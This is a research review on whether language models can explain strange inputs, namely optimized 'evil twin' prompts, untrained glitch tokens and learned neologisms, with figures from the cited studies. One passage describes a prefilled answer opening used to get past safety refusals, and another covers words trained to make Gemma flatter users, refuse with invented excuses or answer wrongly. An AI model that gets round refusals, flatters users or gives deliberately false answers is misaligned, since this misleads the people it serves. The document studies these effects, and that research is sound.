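Researchers can test what each token contributes by deleting it. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, did this mainly with Pythia-6.9B, an open model with no chat training. They took fragments of Wikipedia text, recorded how the model continued them, and searched for ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. The search succeeded in 208 cases. They then deleted tokens from these garbled prompts for as long as the continuation stayed the same.

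Shortening worked for 73% of the prompts, removing an average of 2.6 tokens from each. The removed tokens were probably padding, because the search has to fill ten places even when seven tokens would be enough.

Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens in turn. About three-quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Half had 15 substitutes or fewer, but the average was 303 because a minority could be replaced by almost any token. Rakotonirina and colleagues call these *fillers*, because the position has to be filled but it hardly matters which token fills it.

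Tokens with few substitutes behave more like words. "Iran" could replace "Tehran", and "Irish" could replace "Ireland". In one garbled prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". An explanation that attributed the choice of Arizona to "Phoenix" would be correct, though partial, even though the prompt as a whole makes no sense.

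The last token was the hardest to delete or replace. One garbled prompt contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended in "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues." The medical words supply the subject matter, and "they" determines what kind of phrase can come next. Across the dataset, the last token and the start of the continuation appear together in real text about as often as ordinary neighbouring words do. By contrast, most neighbouring tokens within the garbled prompts never appear together in the model's training data.

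Rakotonirina and colleagues found that ordinary prompts work in much the same way. They could delete 61% of the tokens in these prompts, on average, without changing the continuation, and the last token again mattered most. Garbled prompts therefore seem to work because of how models process text in general. If a model's report about which parts of a garbled prompt matter is wrong, its reports about normal English may be equally wrong.

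OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of the six models trained to follow instructions, had the least padding in its garbled prompts. Only 27% of them contained a token that could be removed, compared with 60% to 86% for the other models, and the average number of removable tokens was 0.4. These figures come from one model and 104 prompts, but it is the only model of the six that someone would sensibly ask for an explanation.

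#### How can padding also matter?

These findings seem to contradict the original evil-twins study. Melamed and colleagues expected many garbled tokens to be irrelevant, but found that replacing them did more damage than replacing tokens in natural prompts. But the studies replaced tokens differently. Melamed and colleagues used a special marker for unknown text, which may itself disturb a model, while Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of ordinary tokens. The studies also measured different things. KL divergence registers any change in the probabilities of the answers, while the deletion test checks only whether the model's top continuation stays the same. A token can be unnecessary for that continuation and still affect how likely the alternatives are.

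The labels "padding" and "filler" therefore describe a fragment's effect on only one continuation. A model's report that the fragment slightly affects its answers can be correct even if that continuation doesn't change.

#### Can people tell which tokens matter?

In the version presented at a workshop in November 2025, Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that human experts can "reliably identify the most influential tokens" afterwards. The experts were the paper's four authors, who marked each token as important or not while looking at both the prompt and its continuation. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest, so their judgements were clearly better than guessing. However, all four agreed on only about 63% of a sample of 50 tokens.

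This gives a sensible minimum standard for self-reports. A model that has seen its own continuation should pick out the important tokens at least as well as four researchers did. Doing so would not show privileged access, because the researchers did it without access to the model's internals.

### The full stop in "Bee Squeak Dickie"

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, gave each token an *influence score*, which is the KL divergence between a prompt and the same prompt without that token:

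influence of token i = KL(full prompt ‖ prompt without token i).

Most models split unusual words into fragments, which makes garbled prompts even harder to interpret, so Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained a tiny model with a whole-word vocabulary on simple children's stories.

One of the natural prompts is "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its garbled counterpart begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom" and ends eight words later with "dancers" and a full stop. It reads like a list of things from a children's book, and a person asked to explain its effect might well say it makes the model tell a story about a bee or some animals.

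The scores don't support that. These are the three most influential tokens in each prompt.

| Rank | Natural prompt | Garbled twin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | full stop (14.80) | full stop (16.23) |
| 2 | Tom (7.65) | Bee (2.75) |
| 3 | played (2.13) | dancers (0.74) |

If the logarithms are natural, deleting the final full stop makes a typical continuation of the garbled prompt about 11 million times less probable, while deleting "Bee" makes it about 16 times less probable. This is probably because the model starts a new sentence of the story after a full stop, but without one it has to continue the sentence from "dancers". Explaining the string's effect in terms of bees would be wrong, or at best would describe a minor influence.

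"Tom" is not among the main causes of the garbled prompt's effect, at least when researchers delete one token at a time. It is the second most influential token in the natural prompt, but it scores no higher than 0.74 in the garbled one. This is surprising because "Tom" is the one name that both prompts share, and it gives a human reader the best clue to the original sentence.

That last condition matters because if two words each suffice to suggest a child at play, deleting either one changes little and both get low scores. Nearly every sentence in a children's story ends with a full stop, so the full stop can't be what makes this string resemble the sentence about Tom more than any other sentence. A good explanation would be that the full stop makes the model begin a new sentence, and the other words, mostly in combination, influence what that sentence is about.

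Meaningful words sometimes rank high. Melamed, McCabe and Huang used Pythia-1.4B to search for a garbled twin of "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website". The twin's final punctuation scored 3.68, and "URL" scored 2.65. For this twin, "it asks for a web address" would fairly describe both the apparent meaning and a large part of the effect.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang repeated the analysis on 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. The top-ranked tokens were most often punctuation in models without chat training and nouns in models with it. Natural prompts also depended heavily on punctuation and nouns. The clearest difference was that the garbled prompts used rarer tokens than the natural ones, though this could be checked only for the two models whose training data was available. They suggest that tokens a model has seldom seen may give the search a stronger signal,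 which would connect optimized prompts to glitch tokens.

### Signs of garbled text in the activations

A model that produces the same output for two prompts may still process them differently. An early study, *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), tested how well two small OPT models from Meta completed facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. For the continent task, a garbled template that included "Antarctica", an equals sign and "sequelsStationrough" worked better than "belongs to the continent of". Across the tasks, the larger model answered 46% of questions correctly with garbled templates made of real tokens, compared with 29% with templates written by people.

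They then compared which internal units each template activated. Overlap scores were 33 to 66 out of 100 for templates of the same kind and 13 to 26 for templates of different kinds. A linear classifier could distinguish human-written from machine-written templates using the activations at any layer.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang found the same separation in their newer models. They took the activations at the last token of each prompt and trained a *probe*, a small classifier, on only the few values that differed most between natural and garbled prompts. The probes were highly accurate in all the model families. The same method did little better than chance at telling apart two sets of natural prompts.

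So the models contain information that could support a correct report that an input is not normal text. They may not use it when they describe an input, though. It also doesn't show what the input does, since a probe that detects garbled text would give the same result for the soil prompt and the star prompt.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang also tested whether garbled prompts steer the model through the activations that most distinguish them from natural prompts. They set those activations to zero and measured how much the model's top ten next-token predictions changed. In most layers, the predictions changed about as much for garbled prompts as for natural ones. A model could therefore detect that its input is strange, and even report this based on a real internal signal, without having any information about what caused its answer.

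### Translating garbled text back into English

The closest anyone in this line of work has come to asking for an explanation is a translation task. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of English sentences that models could turn back into the originals. For a sentence S, they looked for the string x with the highest value of

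Σ log P(S | x, t),

where t is an instruction such as "translate this into natural language", and the sum runs over several such instructions and two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The evil-twins search rewards a string for producing the same *answers* as an instruction. This one rewards it for making models produce the original sentence when asked for a translation.

One original sentence is "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The garbled version mixes code fragments and stray words such as "algebra" and "dinner" with "seastar collected", "14", "starfish" and "One". It doesn't look much like English, but it keeps most of the original words.

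Duan and colleagues tested the translation on two sets of garbled texts and report the results in an appendix. SynContextQA contains short statements about invented companies and people, so that a model can't answer from memory, and SimGSM8K contains simple arithmetic problems. The translation matched the original exactly for 56% of the first set and 66% of the second. An automatic judge, which checks whether one text follows from another, accepted 86% of the first set and 65% of the second. The judge must have wrongly rejected at least one arithmetic translation, because it accepted one fewer than the number of exact matches, and an exact match always follows from the original. Duan and colleagues don't name the model that did the translation.

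These high figures don't come from a fair sample of gibberish. The search kept the candidates that models were most likely to translate correctly, which partly explains the good translation rate. It also began with the words of the original sentence, shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks. When Duan and colleagues removed those words from the starting point and from the permitted replacements, the results were much worse. They acknowledge that, for this reason, their strings are not completely unnatural.

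#### Answering questions about garbled text

In their main experiment, they put the garbled text before a question in plain English, such as what a company had launched. They compared it with the natural text and with the search's starting point, which was the original words in random order with special characters inserted. The table shows the average share of correct answers from five models that were not used in the search: two versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

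| Dataset | Natural text | Shuffled words with noise | Garbled text from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynContextQA | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| SimGSM8K | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

On the invented facts, the models could answer more than half the questions from the original words in shuffled order (middle column), which means that much of the 0.80 requires no special ability to read gibberish. The search still closed about 59% of the gap between shuffled and natural text on the first dataset and 44% on the second. The five models took no part in the search, so this improvement can't be specific to the two models that did.

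Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most influential 70% of the tokens in the original arithmetic problems, which people can read much more easily than the garbled text. The larger Llama 3 model answered only 24% of these shortened problems correctly, against 75% with the garbled text. Duan and colleagues conclude that the garbled text preserves structure that models rely on. A simpler explanation for some of the difference may be that the shortened text is missing necessary information. In their printed example, it omits the number 14, which is needed to work out the total number of arms, while the garbled text keeps it.

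Answering a question about garbled text is easier in one respect than explaining the text, because the question shows the model what to look for. Duan and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of the garbled text and its natural version. The two became much more similar once the model had read the relevant words of the question. Duan and colleagues infer that models don't always understand garbled text on its own, and might treat it differently from the natural version if the question were unrelated. A model could therefore score well on these questions and still answer "What does this say?" poorly.

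### The comparison nobody seems to have made

A limited literature search found no study that asks one model to explain both an optimized prompt and its natural twin. The studies above come close. In the evil-twins study, GPT-4 inferred prompts from another model's answers. Duan and colleagues asked for translations, but only of strings chosen because they could be translated. Cherepanova and Zou print two explanations obtained by accident when garbled prompts failed on Llama 2. One prompt contained "October", "abstract" and "Subject", and was meant to produce a line from an email about a presentation abstract. Llama 2 instead called the input "a cryptic message" and offered an interpretation, but the printed example stops before the interpretation begins. The other prompt contained "html" and was meant to produce "Hunter, Per your request." Llama 2 described it as code for including an image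 in an email, which looks like a guess from "html". Since neither prompt had its intended effect, these replies don't show how the model would explain a prompt that works.

Small models often describe things badly, so a model's description of an evil twin needs to be compared with its description of the natural twin. Suppose the first description reproduces 30% of the evil twin's effect. If the second reproduces 90% of the natural twin's effect, the garbling causes the failure. If the second also reproduces about 30%, the model is poor at describing prompts in general, and the result shows nothing particular about odd inputs.

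Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Melamed, McCabe and Huang found between 624 and 1,118 twins for each of eight small instruction-trained models. An experimenter could ask a model to describe both members of a pair and run the plug-in test on each description, scored by KL divergence. The natural instruction's score would be the target, since no description of its twin needs to do better. The experimenter could give the same strings to a second model to measure how much anyone can infer from leftover words such as "aerate soil". The experimenter could also ask the original model which token matters most and compare its reply with the influence scores.

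Asking a model to explain a garbled prompt can disrupt the prompt's effect, a problem that ordinary prompts hardly raise. Much of the effect comes from the last token, which works because the model's answer follows it immediately. If the experimenter adds "What does this mean?", that token is no longer last, and small changes break many of these prompts, so the model may be describing a string that no longer has its usual effect on it. Duan and colleagues avoided this problem by optimizing their strings with a translation request already in place, but evil twins are not optimized this way. Asking for the explanation after the model has responded to the garbled prompt would preserve the effect. But the model could then read its response and infer a likely prompt from it, as GPT-4 did without seeing the string.

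## Tokens that models cannot repeat or define

The tokens in a garbled prompt are rarer than those in normal text, but the model can evidently use them, because the prompt steers it. Glitch tokens are rarer still, and a model may be unable even to repeat them, which is much easier than explaining them.

### How a token misses its training

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often using different text from the training text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. Each merge adds a token, so a username that appears in thousands of forum comments can get a token of its own. If the developers leave those comments out of the training text, the vocabulary contains a token that never appears in training.

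*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) also found stranger ways for such tokens to enter a vocabulary. StarCoder2, a coding model, got several long tokens from a single document that repeats a passage of placeholder Latin. Other tokens are fragments left over from merging. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome" because the merging procedure created it as a step toward "TheNitromeFan", but the fragment is never used when the full name appears in text.

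In most models, a token's input embedding changes during training only when the token appears in the text. The embedding of an absent token keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which pulls the model's numbers slightly towards zero at every step. Either way, the embedding contains almost no information about the string, so the model has trouble reading the token. The vectors that the model uses to predict tokens change at every step. Since an absent token is never the right prediction, the model learns to give it a very low probability, which makes the token hard to write.

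In OLMo, whose training data is public, Land and Bartolo found that the size of a token's embedding closely tracked how often the token had appeared in training. Across the models they tested, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, and the source of the vocabulary mattered a great deal. In GPT-NeoX 20B, whose vocabulary was built from its own training dataset, only 10 of the 993 tokens they most suspected of being under-trained failed their test, compared with 200 of 999 in GPT-J 6B, which borrowed GPT-2's vocabulary.

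### The discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp"

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding these tokens by accident while clustering the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J and looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few strings kept appearing, among them "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", though they were unrelated to the other words in the clusters. A web search turned up little about them, so they asked ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it output "distribute". It repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182" and "guiActiveUn" as "reception".

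They then tested davinci-instruct-beta, an instruction-following version of GPT-3, with twelve wordings of the request "Please can you repeat back the string". The model sometimes gave a different word or wrote "I can't hear you" or "You are not authorized to access this information." It answered one string with "You're a jerk." Asked to repeat "externalTo", it once replied that another glitch token, "SpaceEngineers", means "to make a sound like a frog". The replies could also change between runs at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable token.

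To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked this model to repeat all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, then gave the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 tokens. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". ChatGPT seemed to have been patched by 14 February 2023.

In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) gave three models without instruction training a few examples of copying, then a string to copy. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 glitch tokens but all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits, so the glitch tokens' odd appearance does not explain the failures. The model presumably received each nonsense string as several short, familiar tokens. GPT2-xl, a much smaller model, copied 43 of the 85 glitch tokens, so size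 doesn't explain the failures either.

In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the first post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, readers traced several of the names to members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards one comment at a time. One reader suggested that r/counting comments were in the sample used to build the vocabulary, and that OpenAI later filtered them out of the training text because they contained little except numbers. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it against GPT-3's training data. Another reader noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames as numbers, which would fit the "182". If the model learned that association from the forum, its training text must have included at least a few of the forum's comments.

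### Wrong copies, false definitions and admissions of failure

These replies differ in how informative they are about the model. "Distribute" is a copying error and gives no information about the model's own state. The claim about the frog is a confident but false definition. "I don't understand" is the only reply that would warn a user, and it is an accurate self-report if the model couldn't read the string.

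Even that reply may be accurate by luck. The same GPT-3 model also generated replies saying that users lacked permission to post comments, so "I can't hear you" may be another stock phrase for a conversation that has gone wrong. "I can't say that" could be false, since a LessWrong commenter eventually got ChatGPT to write "Skydragon", one of the tokens it normally failed to repeat.

Another reader's test suggests that a model can seem evasive when it has misread the question. The reader asked ChatGPT what a three-character glitch token was, and ChatGPT replied that the question didn't contain enough information. When asked to repeat the original question, it wrote, "What is?" ChatGPT had apparently read the question without its last word, so its reply was sensible. This was one conversation, but asking a model to repeat the question is a good way to tell a reading failure from a refusal.

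Land and Bartolo report a similar problem with OpenAI's models before GPT-4o. These models often replaced a glitch token with other text, and then couldn't tell their incorrect output from the input. So asking the model whether it has made a mistake is not a reliable check.

#### The 2024 taxonomy

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count of glitch tokens. They asked seven models to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens and give its length, and called the token a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 entries across three vocabularies. They sorted the failures into five symptoms, and the table shows each symptom's share for the repetition task, rounded to whole percentages.

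| Model | Spelling mistake | Incapability | Hallucinatory completion | Question repetition | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 13% | 0% | 10% | 24% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | 0% | 1% | 16% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 24% | 72% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 0% | 16% | 27% | 30% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14% | 0% | 11% | 26% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 0% | 14% | 28% | 47% |
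| Vicuna 13B | 21% | 0% | 15% | 25% | 39% |

The rate of honest admissions can't be calculated from Li and colleagues' figures. Their "incapability" category covers replies in which a model says that it can't do the task. Only GPT-4 gave such replies, in 0.98% of its repetition failures and 2.65% of its spelling failures. But the category also includes refusals over content. The example for repetition is GPT-4 declining to repeat an offensive word, which it had presumably read correctly. Li and colleagues also classified GPT-4's reply that there was "no string provided" as question repetition, though it may describe quite accurately what the model could read.

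The test also discouraged models from admitting that they couldn't read a token. To get past safety refusals, the prompts supplied the start of the model's answer, "Of course! Here is the repeated string". A model that has apparently agreed to the task is less likely to say that it can't read the token. The near-absence of such admissions is therefore weak evidence about what these models would have said without that opening.

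Asking for a definition shows the danger more clearly. Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about the game studio Nitrome and got an appropriate answer. When they removed one space from the question, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model wrote about curry dishes instead. A user unfamiliar with the studio would have no reason to doubt the second answer.

Some of the 7,895 tokens probably failed for reasons other than lack of training. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B use the same vocabulary and training data, but they shared only about a third of their glitch tokens. A token that one model handles and the other doesn't almost certainly appeared in the training data.

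### Finding glitch tokens

The simplest method is to ask a model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, which Li and colleagues say typically took them over a week. Land and Bartolo's method first ranks tokens by how untrained their embeddings look, then tests only the most suspicious 2%. A token fails if the model gives it a probability below 1% in prompts where repeating it is the obvious continuation. On OLMo, this method found 175 failures among 993 candidates, and testing nearly the entire vocabulary of 49,575 tokens found only 16 more.

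Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search for uncertainty instead of unusual embeddings. They ask the model to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction at the point where t should appear:

H(t) = −Σ P(v | t) log P(v | t).

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and P(v | t) is the probability that the model gives to v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. Computing it for every token would be slow, so the program starts from one token t₀ and uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings:

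H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e(t) − e(t₀)),

where e(t) is the embedding of t. The program tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates and continues from the most uncertain of them. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts. On ten open models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 tokens chosen this way were glitches, 10.5% more than the best earlier method found.

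This success also matters for self-reports, because it means that a model's output probabilities often show uncertainty before it produces "distribute" or something equally wrong. That signal could support an honest "I can't read that", although the model may not use it, as with the internal signs of garbled text.

### Repair by splitting the token

Recent models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers also tested ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using the repetition, spelling and length tests from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of them. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each model's vocabulary failed at least one test.

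That is far more than Land and Bartolo's 0.1–1%, but most of the difference probably comes from the definition of a glitch token. Here, a single wrong character count makes a token a glitch. If only failures to repeat a token count, the share for Qwen3.8-27B falls from 11.9% to 6.8%. Even this test requires an exact copy, so a model that writes "website" for "bsite" fails.

One example is "fortawesome". Given the name with a space, as "fort awesome", the model correctly described an icon library. Without the space, the name was a single glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts.

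Earlier repairs worked inside the model. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects abnormal values in the middle layers. It repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens on five open models, but only 24.63% in the newer tests on ten models. GlitchPatch leaves the model unchanged and instead changes how the software splits text into tokens. For each glitch token, it looks for other token sequences that spell exactly the same string and that the model handles well. It tests up to eight promising sequences, picks the best and checks it again with new prompts. Whenever the glitch token appears in an input, the software substitutes the chosen sequence, which leaves the user's text unchanged.

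This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens on average, and 82.2% of those that had failed the repetition test. Normal tokens can't get worse, because the software never replaces them. The choice of pieces matters a lot, since splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes fixed only about half of them on the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no possible replacement because they were single bytes or short units that normal tokens couldn't spell.

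### A failure to read

The repaired model has the same weights and receives the same text, yet it can now say what "fortawesome" is. It must already have had the knowledge and the ability to express it, but lacked a usable representation of the name. Its answer about a game, before the repair, resembles that of a person who mishears a word and defines the word they thought they heard. That person has misunderstood the question, which is no evidence that they are bad at introspection.

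Better copying alone would be weaker support for this conclusion, because repeating a token requires writing it as well as reading it. A model might read a token correctly but fail to produce it because it has learned never to predict it. Splitting the token avoids both problems, since the model can then copy the pieces. Questions about the thing a token names test reading more directly, because the answer need not contain the token. In tests on five models, Tang and colleagues found that accuracy on such questions rose from 43.7% to 69.3% after the repair. Difficulty reading the tokens was therefore a large part of the problem, although about three in ten answers were still wrong.

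Before testing whether a model can explain an odd string, researchers should check that it can read the string, for example by asking the model to spell it. If it can't, a bad explanation doesn't show whether the model has self-knowledge, but researchers can still test whether it knows that it can't read the string. Comparing nonsense strings with glitch tokens may be a fair test, since GPT-J copied every nonsense string but few glitch tokens. A model that could judge its own reading would say that it can read a nonsense string but not "SolidGoldMagikarp", even though people find the second much easier to read.

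## New words the model is asked to define

Neologisms are the opposite of glitch tokens because researchers train only the new word's embedding. In *Position: We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed neologisms as names for concepts that people and models have no shared word for. Their first two examples controlled the length and variety of a model's answers. Hewitt and colleagues then trained more of these words for Gemma-3-4B-IT and asked it what they meant.

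A neologism is a cleaner test than a garbled prompt. The researchers know which behaviour it is meant to produce because they chose it, and the word contains no fragments like "aerate soil" that would help the model guess its meaning.

### Training one vector

Hewitt and colleagues trained one word for each of seven behaviours, such as giving short answers or flattering the user. They had a strong language model answer 700 varied questions three times each, following an added instruction such as "Be as concise as possible." In the training data, they replaced that instruction with "Give me a ~ answer", where "~" stands for the new word. Training then adjusted the word's vector to make the concise answers more probable and Gemma's usual answers less probable.

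Each vector started as a copy of an existing word's embedding. The three words about length started from "accurate" and the other four from "single". Gemma received only the vector for each word, never a definition or the name used in the paper, such as "~wrong".

The researchers asked about each word in two ways. They had Gemma list synonyms, which they tried out one at a time ("Give me a lengthy answer"). They also gave it a questionnaire of twelve questions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, condensed the replies into one long description. This was the first use of the plug-in test. On 100 new questions, they scored the word, the description and the synonyms by the formula

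(result − Gemma's usual result) / (training answers' result − Gemma's usual result).

A score of 100% means Gemma's answers showed the behaviour as strongly as the training answers did. For the first four behaviours in the table, the result is a count of words or sentences, or the percentage of words that are "like". Gemini-2.5-Pro rated the last three on a scale from 1 to 10. The first synonym is the one Gemma gave most often.

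| Trained behaviour | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
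| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The clearest failure is the new word for "like". The new word raised the share of "like" from 0.3% of all words to 9.3%, but the model's description of it raised the share only to 3.1%. The description specifies a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and ideas in small pieces, and it lists "like" as one of several informal fillers.

The description of the word for long answers did better than its 39% suggests, because it lengthened answers about as much as the word itself did. The word raised the average length only modestly, from 778 words to 1,046, while the training answers averaged 1,512. The description raised it to 1,061.

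A description can score above 100% without matching the instruction behind the training answers. The description of the word for wrong answers calls for frequent replies of one random word or a string of random characters, but the training answers came from an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. Random characters are presumably rated high for wrongness, but a user who had read the description would be watching for gibberish and might believe a fluent false answer. The training answers for the refusal word came from an instruction to refuse and make up an excuse. Its description mentions neither and calls for vague and incomplete replies instead, but it still scored 76%.

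### "Lack" and other odd synonyms

Single words did much worse than descriptions on average, and their scores were only weakly related to how good they were as synonyms. For the word that lengthened answers, Gemma suggested "detailed", "extensive", "lengthy" and "voluminous", all of which a person would accept. But asking for a "lengthy" answer closed only 13% of the gap, and asking for a "detailed" one made answers slightly shorter.

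The odd synonym "lack" came from an informal early experiment with the new word that produced one-sentence answers. Gemma gave the word a pronunciation and an invented etymology, Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" as a synonym along with "absence", "zero" and "void". In a blog post about the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that "lack" looked like a negative result until the team tried it in a prompt.

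The resulting drop from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 closed 65% of the gap to the training answers, which averaged 1.2. Asked for a tiramisu recipe as "a lack answer", Gemma wrote "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Hewitt notes that explicitly requesting a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so he considers "lack" the better description of the new word.

Hewitt and colleagues call words like this *machine-only synonyms*, words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on a model. "Lack" also affects models other than Gemma. It cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4. According to a third-party summary of the conference version of Hewitt and colleagues' paper, it also cut GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5.

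"Give me a lack answer" isn't normal English, and a person would probably ask what it meant. A chat model usually answers anyway, and the word's associations influence the answer. "Lack" suggests that something is missing, and an answer missing most of its usual content is short. Nearly all of Gemma's other suggestions are about absence or negation, which fits this explanation.

Larger models may respond to "lack" because they read it as a garbled form of "laconic", an ordinary English word for brief. The same summary reports that GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic". If GPT-5 was correcting the spelling, its response is not evidence that models share a hidden meaning of "lack".

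The 65% also needs a comparison that the paper doesn't give. Hewitt and colleagues measured "lack" against questions with no added request, but almost any adjective in that slot might change how Gemma answers. Asking for an "accurate" answer, for example, cut the average length from 787 words to 597, 27% of the way to the short training answers. Asking for a "record" answer, however, barely changed the number of sentences. Trying a few dozen random words would show how unusual "lack" is.

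"Nonfunctional" is another of the stronger synonyms. The paper's text says asking for a nonfunctional answer produces incorrect answers, but both of its synonym tables list the word under refusals, where it closed 44% of the gap. The raw ratings give the same figure, so the text is probably mistaken.

### Traces of the starting word

Some of Gemma's synonyms seem to describe the word a vector started from rather than what it learned. The word for "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". These scored between 27% and 58%, but since "accurate" itself scored 27%, part of that success may be luck, because Gemma may have named the starting point and requests for exactness happen to shorten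 its answers.

The starting word can't explain all of Gemma's answers, though. Four vectors began as copies of "single", and Gemma gave a different list for each. It listed "unmatched" and "unrivaled" for flattery, "ineffective" and "unproductive" for refusals, and "small" and "tiny" for wrong answers. The model and the questions were the same, so the differences must come from how training changed the vectors. In Lindsey's terms, the reports are at least partly grounded, but they can still be inaccurate, as "small" is for a word that produces wrong answers.

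### Displaying a behaviour and describing it

The long descriptions are the best evidence in the paper that a model can explain an odd input, but Gemini wrote them from Gemma's replies. Gemma was asked, in three wordings each, for synonyms, a description of the responses the word produces, the tone of the coming reply, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. Every question ended with "Give me a ~ answer", so the word was affecting Gemma's writing while Gemma was supposed to be explaining it. Gemini also received Gemma's replies to nearly the same questions without the word. Comparing the two sets makes it easy to work out what the word does, even if Gemma's explanations are wrong.

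Hewitt and colleagues raise this problem for the word for "like", and the published replies support their suspicion. None of the twelve replies states that the word makes Gemma use "like" more often. When the researchers asked directly what such responses are, Gemma talked about individual elements and single thoughts, which again sounds like the starting word. But many of the replies are full of "like" and "you know", and the line about informal fillers in Gemini's summary probably comes from that style. Even 32% may therefore be too much credit for Gemma's own account.

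The problem may be just as serious for flattery, where the description scored 100%. In one reply, Gemma called flattery responses "a deliberate, almost robotic, and often overly formal way of speaking". Its other two direct descriptions were of a playful way to avoid answering questions, and none of the three mentions praise. But when asked about its tone, Gemma promised one "almost as impressive as you, my dear" and said it would acknowledge the reader's exceptional intellect. That reply partly describes flattery, but it mostly flatters the reader. Gemini's summary begins with an instruction to compliment the user, which anyone could have inferred from the compliments alone.

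The evidence that Gemma was describing the behaviour is better for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Gemma wrote that the responses are self-contained and "expressed in exactly one sentence", and it hadn't yet given an answer from which it could have inferred this. In other replies, it added that the sentence should be an exact quote, which is wrong and may be a trace of "accurate".

Gemini also had to choose between conflicting replies. Gemma wrote that the word for wrong answers meant responses that show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", but it also described their tone as "both friendly and helpful". Gemini left the second claim out of its summary. The 83% average is therefore partly due to Gemini.

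A control experiment could show how much Gemma's self-reports contributed. Researchers could give Gemini ordinary answers that Gemma wrote under each word's influence, with no questions about the word, and ask for an instruction that would produce them. GPT-4 did this for the evil twins. If Gemini's instructions also averaged about 83%, the self-reports would have added nothing. The paper doesn't include this test. Its plug-in results also cover only the seven simple behaviours, although Hewitt and colleagues trained words for five more complex concepts, such as references to islands, and found that most of the words worked well.

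### Later tests on other models

A few studies have followed up on the idea, but none repeats it exactly. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) report in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that their model occasionally answered questions about a new word by making up more new words. Such replies don't help a human reader, but nobody seems to have checked whether the invented words affect the model.

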